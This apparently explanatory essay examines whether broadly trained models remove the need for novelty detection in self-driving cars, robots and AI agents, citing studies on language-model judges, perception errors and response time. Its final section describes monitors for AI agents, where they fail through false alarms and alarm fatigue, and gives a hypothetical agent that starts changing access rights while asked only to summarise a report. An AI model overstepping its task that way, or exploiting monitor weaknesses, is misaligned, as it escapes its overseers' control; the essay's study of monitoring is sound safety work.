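In 2020, MIT Technology Review observed that American and European standards for medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. Regulators have since paid more attention to what happens after release. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance advising makers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance in use. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data throughout a device's life. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but its rules for AI in medical devices had not taken effect by late 2026.

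A monitor that detects novel inputs is of limited use if nobody is allowed to act on its alarms. Subasri and colleagues point out that the rules do not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. FDA guidance from December 2024 partly addresses this by letting a maker describe planned changes in advance and carry them out later without a new application. A maker can plan to retrain a model on next year's patients but would struggle to describe in advance the update that a new disease will require.

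These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, who may not know that a hospital has changed a blood test or that its nurses have stopped trusting an alert. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want each hospital to have a committee that monitors its models and an easy way for staff to report problems. They also want the committee to tell staff how it responded to their reports, since a nurse who hears nothing back has little reason to report the next problem.

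## Whether broadly trained models remove the need for detection

A classifier whose only labels are pedestrian, cyclist and deer has to give a kangaroo one of those labels. A model trained on much of the internet has learned from thousands of pictures of kangaroos, as well as pictures of flooded roads and textbook accounts of rare diseases. It can also answer in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. When an input is new, it can reason from what it has learned about similar things, much as a human driver would. If all this is right, novelty detection made up for narrow training, and adding a detector to a broadly trained model would mostly add false alarms.

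The argument that broadly trained models remove the need for detection is largely right about coverage, because these models have learned from far more than any fleet of cars could record. But to keep a car safe, the model must also recognise a kangaroo in front of it and work out what that means for the drive, all before the car reaches the animal.

### What counts as novel

Broad training makes it hard to define which inputs are outside the training data. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. Nobody can look through that many images to check whether any show a kangaroo at night in the rain, and many developers keep their training data secret, so an engineer who buys such a model cannot determine the limits of its training distribution.

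Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from what the model has learned. A carmaker writes the ODD itself, so it can check whether the car is within the ODD without seeing the training data. The model may still have gaps within the ODD, which engineers have to find by testing.

Another option is to measure novelty against the system's own operating record. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that stores scenes a robot has handled without trouble and treats a new scene as anomalous if it is unlike all of them. A kangaroo is then novel to a fleet that has never encountered one, however many kangaroos are in the model's training data. This definition of novelty suits a safety case better because a fleet's safety record is evidence only about the kinds of situation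 the fleet has encountered.

### Gains from pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before training it for a particular task. In 2021, Fort and colleagues showed how much this can help with near novelty. They took familiar images from the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and novel ones from the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The best earlier AUROC was 0.85. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, reached 0.96. The researchers scored roughly the same when they tried a version of the task by eye.

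Pretraining labels accounted for part of the gain. When the team compared two transformers of similar accuracy, the one pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 0.93 and the one pretrained without them had 0.89. ImageNet-21k almost certainly includes cars, birds and ships, so the network had probably already seen the categories that were "novel" to the task. The gain supports the objection, because broad pretraining made these categories easier to separate, but it is weaker evidence about objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

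Pretraining raised the AUROC on the bacterial sequences by about as much, from 0.66 to 0.775, but this was only slightly better than the likelihood ratio's 0.755 without pretraining. The pretraining data also included unlabelled sequences from genera outside the ten familiar ones.

A broadly trained model can also misclassify an object it would otherwise recognize if the phrases it is given don't include the right one. CLIP scores how well a picture matches each of several phrases, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a picture of a kangaroo scores 1 for "pedestrian", 0 for "cyclist" and 3 for "deer". The exponentials are 2.7, 1.0 and 20.1, so "deer" gets a probability of 0.84. If a developer adds the phrase "kangaroo" without changing the model, and it scores 6, its exponential is 403.4 and the three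 original phrases together get only 0.06.

Fort and colleagues measured this effect on the CIFAR images. With only the names of the familiar categories, CLIP had an AUROC of 0.69. Adding the names of the novel ones raised it to 0.95. Adding the name of every known animal would probably be enough to detect the kangaroo, but few people would think to add "pickup towed backwards at an angle", the situation behind two of Waymo's collisions. Scale alone does not solve the problem, since even the largest network that Li and colleagues tested left some novel classes mixed with familiar ones.

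### Judging an unusual scene

Tesla's driver-assistance system has braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards and disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The system arguably identified the objects correctly but failed to account for their context. A language model might do better because it can reason that a traffic light on a truck does not control traffic.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) rebuilt these scenes in a driving simulator and added others, such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings. A language model then reasoned step by step about whether anything on the list could mislead the car.

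Later experiments varied the judge and the task. Sinha and colleagues reused the simulated scenes to test judges that work directly from the image, including GPT-4V and a method that used CLIP to compare each image with stored images from uneventful driving. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) asked language models which scenes were dangerous for a legged robot in a room under construction. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed two newer models a simulated road with the car's planned path drawn on it and asked whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

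| Study | Judge | Anomalies or dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Language model with the detector's list of objects | 92% | 22% |
| | Language model with an error-free list | 100% | 8% |
| Sinha and colleagues | GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| | CLIP, with stored images from the same routes | 86% | 5% |
| | CLIP, with stored images from other routes only | 99% | 57% |
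| Ganai and colleagues | o4-mini, given descriptions of the room | 100% | 30% |
| Marques and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, asked directly | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| | Cosmos-Reason2, asked directly | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL after calibration | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| | Cosmos-Reason2 after calibration | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The tests differ too much for a ranking. All were run in simulation except the legged robot test, which used data recorded from a real machine.

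The 92% in the first row could overstate how well the language model detects anomalies. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the model raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms for each look separately. The model looks ten times at an anomaly that is in view for five seconds, and a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of looks would catch such an anomaly 92% of the time. However, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught only 48% of the anomalies under the same counting rule, with almost the same false-alarm rate (21%), so most of the language model's advantage is probably real.

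These results support the objection when the danger depends on what a scene means and the description of the scene is accurate. But the language model still raises false alarms too often for use in a car. At ordinary traffic lights, it raised an alarm on 46% of its checks, or about once a second.

The hazards in Marques and colleagues' task were pedestrians on the road, cars braking hard and walls, all of which appear many times in a broadly trained model's data. When asked directly, both models missed most of the paths that led to a collision. Both are small, with 8 billion parameters, and the largest current models may do better.

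Calibration raised the detection rate. The team trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, using labelled examples, and set thresholds intended to flag 90% of dangerous paths. The improvement suggests that the models contained information about danger that their direct answers did not reflect. But roughly three in four of the calibrated Qwen3-VL's alarms were false, on data where about one frame in six was dangerous. The thresholds' mathematical guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so the part of the system meant to provide safety still depends on the closed-world assumption.

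A general judge also lacks information about the weaknesses of the particular machine it monitors. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model acting as judge flagged 86% of scenes with an extra object that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of scenes with one that did not, which agrees well with human intuition. But the arm failed in about 30% of trials even with no extra object on the table, often by reaching repeatedly for empty space, and the judge could not have predicted these failures from anything in the scene.

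### Seeing what is there

When Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model an error-free list of objects, it detected every anomaly, so its misses came from bad descriptions. The model could not detect when a description was bad. On ordinary scenes, it raised an alarm for only 9% of the object detector's errors and for 42% of the cases where the detector was right. A conventional uncertainty score caught 80% of the errors with about the same rate of false alarms.

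Current models can take in images directly, without a separate object detector, but they still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row.

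If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The higher figure means mistakes cluster on particular questions, and different companies' models often fail on the same ones. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A carmaker that used one company's model to check another's might therefore gain less protection than it expected.

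Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

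Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so these error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of everyday questions. Individual people working with pen and paper answered 91% of the original versions correctly, fewer than the best models did. But people were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were weakest, and driving is largely a visual task.

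The objection is therefore weakest on perception. A model trained on millions of pictures of traffic cones can still misjudge which lane a row of them closes. In 2026, some of Waymo's cars drove between cones even though cones were not new to them.

### Whether the models express doubt

A model that misreads a picture could still be safe if it expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to label wrong answers for signs of doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With a second labelling model, the figures were lower but the order was the same. The models declined to commit to anything definite in only 4% of wrong answers.

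The hedging in 39% of wrong answers may not help identify errors, because the team did not label hedging in the correct answers. If Anthropic's models also hedge on 39% of correct answers, hedging gives no information about which answers are wrong.

Some of the mistakes resemble the kangaroo labelled as a deer. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Broad training may make such errors more likely because it supplies familiar answers to many nearly identical questions.

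A developer could also ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where repetition gives no warning. Repetition would be nearly useless for GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, which has about a 2.5% chance of failing a question at least once in four tries and a 2.1% chance of failing all four. For the runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, the figures are 4.2% and 1.6%, so disagreement would catch more of its errors.

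### Time to respond

A broadly trained model's judgement can be correct but come too late for a car to avoid an obstacle. Sinha and colleagues timed each part of their system on a small computer of the kind a drone can carry. Converting a scene description into numbers for comparison with past scenes took 0.03 seconds. Getting a reasoned answer over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds from a smaller GPT model and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 567 metres while waiting for GPT-4's answer.

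They therefore used the quick comparison as a novelty detector and consulted the language model only after an alarm, to decide whether the anomaly was dangerous and choose a fallback. While the language model ran, a planner kept the drone on a course from which it could still reach every available fallback, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated flights with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing site that the language model chose. It did so in only 23% of flights with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that looked for an escape route only after the alarm. These figures don't measure whether the language model's choice was right.

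The team also flew a real drone in a few staged situations. It diverted when another drone was on its landing spot. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, the language model correctly let the landing go ahead. A car in fast traffic has fewer safe ways to wait for such an answer than a drone, which can hover.

Ganai and colleagues moved the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places, and a language model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone only has to compare the descriptions of nearby places with the stored dangers, which takes 0.011 seconds, and plan a route, which takes about 1.3 seconds.

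On the legged robot's data, the best version of this quick comparison caught 82% of dangerous scenes with 2% false alarms, a better balance than any of the language models achieved when asked directly. But its accuracy depended on which model converted the descriptions into numbers. The model that did best on the robot's data was the worst of three on invented scenes for a self-driving boat, so a developer would have to choose one without knowing which suits the next environment.

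Newer models can answer faster, but this may make them less reliable. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92% to 74% at its lowest reasoning effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause a collision. It describes a specialised monitor that signals novelty in under 0.1 seconds.

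The published designs that address response time count against the objection because they still depend on detection. Sinha and colleagues use a novelty detector to decide when to consult the language model, and Ganai and colleagues assume that another monitor has already raised an alarm. In both designs, broad training improves the response after detection.

### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Comparing its inputs with its training data reveals little, because almost any request or document resembles something on the internet. A monitor can instead look for requests and behaviour that are unusual for that agent in that job. For example, if an agent asked to summarise a report starts changing who can access the report, its behaviour does not fit the task,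 even though each command may be ordinary.

Sinha and colleagues' method of comparing a robot with its own past also applies here, with the same main difficulty. It may flag a good solution that nobody had thought of and miss a harmful action that looks routine. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and the flags are independent, it will interrupt 87% of harmless 200-step tasks.

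Unlike a car, an office agent can usually pause with little disruption while a person checks what it is doing. Chow's rule therefore justifies an alarm at a lower probability of error. The early-warning argument still applies because the agent has to pause before it does something irreversible, and reviewers are as prone to alarm fatigue as other operators.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes broadly trained robot models, which follow written instructions, as brittle when conditions change. It presents a monitor that reads a model's internal activity to predict failures, with stated limits on its rates of missed failures and false alarms. On tasks absent from the monitor's training, those limits held in at most 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier monitors.

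*RESCUE* (2026) measured whether acting on the alarms helps. It compared 128,340 alternative continuations of 1,562 robot episodes to find out what an intervention would have changed. Some monitors that scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing did more harm than good once the comparison included false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening. A robot's ability to recover also depended on which intervention was available, so the same alarm could be worth acting on in one system but not in another.
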